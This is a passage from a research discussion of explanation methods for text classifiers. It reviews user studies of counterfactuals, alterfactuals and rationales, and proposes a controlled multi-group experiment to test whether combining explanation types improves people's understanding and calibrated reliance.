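Some experiments outside text have tested two explanations of the model itself. They paired counterfactuals with "alterfactuals", which change features that don't affect the prediction to show that those features are irrelevant. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), people who saw only alterfactuals understood the model better than those who saw both kinds. In *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), which used image classifiers, people who saw both predicted the model's outputs better than those who saw only counterfactuals.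 But alterfactuals alone also beat counterfactuals, so the improvement may have come from the alterfactuals and not from the combination. Comparing the pair only with counterfactuals would not have revealed this.

The same idea would work for text. For example, changing "comedy" to "drama" in the toy classifier's input leaves the label positive. Most systems discard such edits, but these experiments suggest that they are worth testing separately.

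In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of a fake-review classifier, participants strongly preferred written explanations to highlighted words, and several suggested using both. One wanted a short note beside each highlight explaining its relevance. Both ideas are reasonable, but the results for the composite in Hase and Bansal's study show that a format that users like may not improve their understanding. The small artifact study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured performance, and its results favoured a combination.

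### A test that would isolate the combination

To find out whether a combination helps, researchers would need to compare it with each of its parts under the same conditions. The four kinds of explanation can be shown alone, in six pairs or all together. With a no-explanation group, this makes 12 groups. The test below adds two more groups as controls.

| Group | What participants see | Purpose |
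|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Texts and predictions only | Measures learning from examples and practice |
| Single kinds (four groups) | Attribution, edits, influential examples or a rationale | Finds the best single kind |
| Pairs (six groups) | Two kinds for each prediction | Shows whether a second kind adds anything |
| Full pool | All four kinds | Shows whether more continues to help |
| Swapped explanations | All four kinds, taken from another classifier that gave the same label | Measures help that comes from general knowledge of the task |
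| Accurate description | A hand-written account of a fault planted in the classifier | Checks that the test can detect a good explanation |

The swapped group adapts a control that Mayne and colleagues used for rationales. If its members improve as much as those who see the full pool, people are learning about the task from the explanations, not about this classifier. The group with an accurate description serves the same purpose as the hand-written explanations in *ALMANACS*. If even that group doesn't improve, a poor result in the other groups is only weak evidence that their explanations are bad.

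The classifier should be a small language model with open weights, fine-tuned on a known set of texts, so that researchers can calculate gradients and influence scores and the classifier can write its own rationales. If a second model wrote the rationales, it would need evidence such as word scores, so the rationale group would indirectly see attributions too. The task should also be hard enough that people can't simply work out the label themselves. In Warren and colleagues' trial run, participants who had to judge whether a claim was true concentrated on the documents and ignored the model, so the researchers changed the question to one about using the model's verdict.

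**The test texts.** No explanation should contain the answer to a test question or let readers calculate it. In the toy example, the deletion score for "unpredictable" is 0.168, so anyone who has seen it can calculate that "best comedy" gets 0.858 − 0.168 = 0.690. Someone who has seen the "finest" edit already knows its result. A fairer question is how the classifier labels a new text, such as "finest drama". The toy classifier gives it a probability of 0.142, so the label is negative. Someone who saw only word scores might expect praise to get a positive label, while someone who saw the "finest" edit has a reason to predict a negative one. The set should include questions that favour each kind of explanation, and researchers should choose them before seeing any results.

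The edited test texts should also be realistic, like the cases Mayne and colleagues used, to avoid odd wording such as "vibrant with devoid events". Half of all test items should be ones the classifier gets wrong.

Every group should have the same fixed time for each explained text, such as two minutes. Hase and Bansal let people read at their own pace, so a composite could have gained from extra study time. With a fixed limit, people who see four explanations have less time for each, as they would at work. A follow-up should also give one group twice as much of the best single kind of explanation, such as two edits instead of one. Otherwise, a pair might do better only because it contains more information, as three sentences did better than one in Hong and Roth's test.

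To measure understanding, each group, including the one without explanations, should make predictions before and after the study phase. The effect of an explanation is its group's improvement minus that of the group without explanations. If accuracy rises from 63% to 70% with a pair of explanations and from 63% to 66% without any, the pair added 4 percentage points and practice added 3.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations make people follow advice more often without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect. Testing how accurately participants predict the classifier's labels would not reveal this problem. Participants should therefore also see new texts with the classifier's labels and decide whether to accept each label or send it for review. The share of wrong labels they accept measures misplaced trust. It should be reported with the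 share of correct labels they accept, because a participant who sent every label for review would also accept no wrong ones.

Participants should also give their confidence in each prediction as a percentage. If they are 85% confident on average and right 65% of the time, they are overconfident by 20 points. Ratings of trust in the system cannot replace these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of human decisions with AI, lists trust ratings as a common subjective measure, separate from measures of behavior.

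Putting 184 people in each of the 14 groups would take more than 2,500 people, so it makes sense to test in two stages. The first would have 27 people in each group, enough to detect a gain of about 10 points over no explanation. The second would use new people and new texts to compare five groups: no explanation, the best single kind, twice as much of that kind, the best pair and the full pool. With 184 people in each, it could detect a difference of 4 points between any two groups chosen in advance. The two stages would take about 1,300 people in total.

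The second stage must use new participants. The best of six pairs in a small study usually leads partly by chance, and retesting it on the same people would preserve that advantage. The researchers should also publish their criterion for success before the second stage begins. A suitable criterion is that people predict the classifier's output better with the pair than with the best single kind of explanation, in either quantity, without accepting a larger share of wrong labels.
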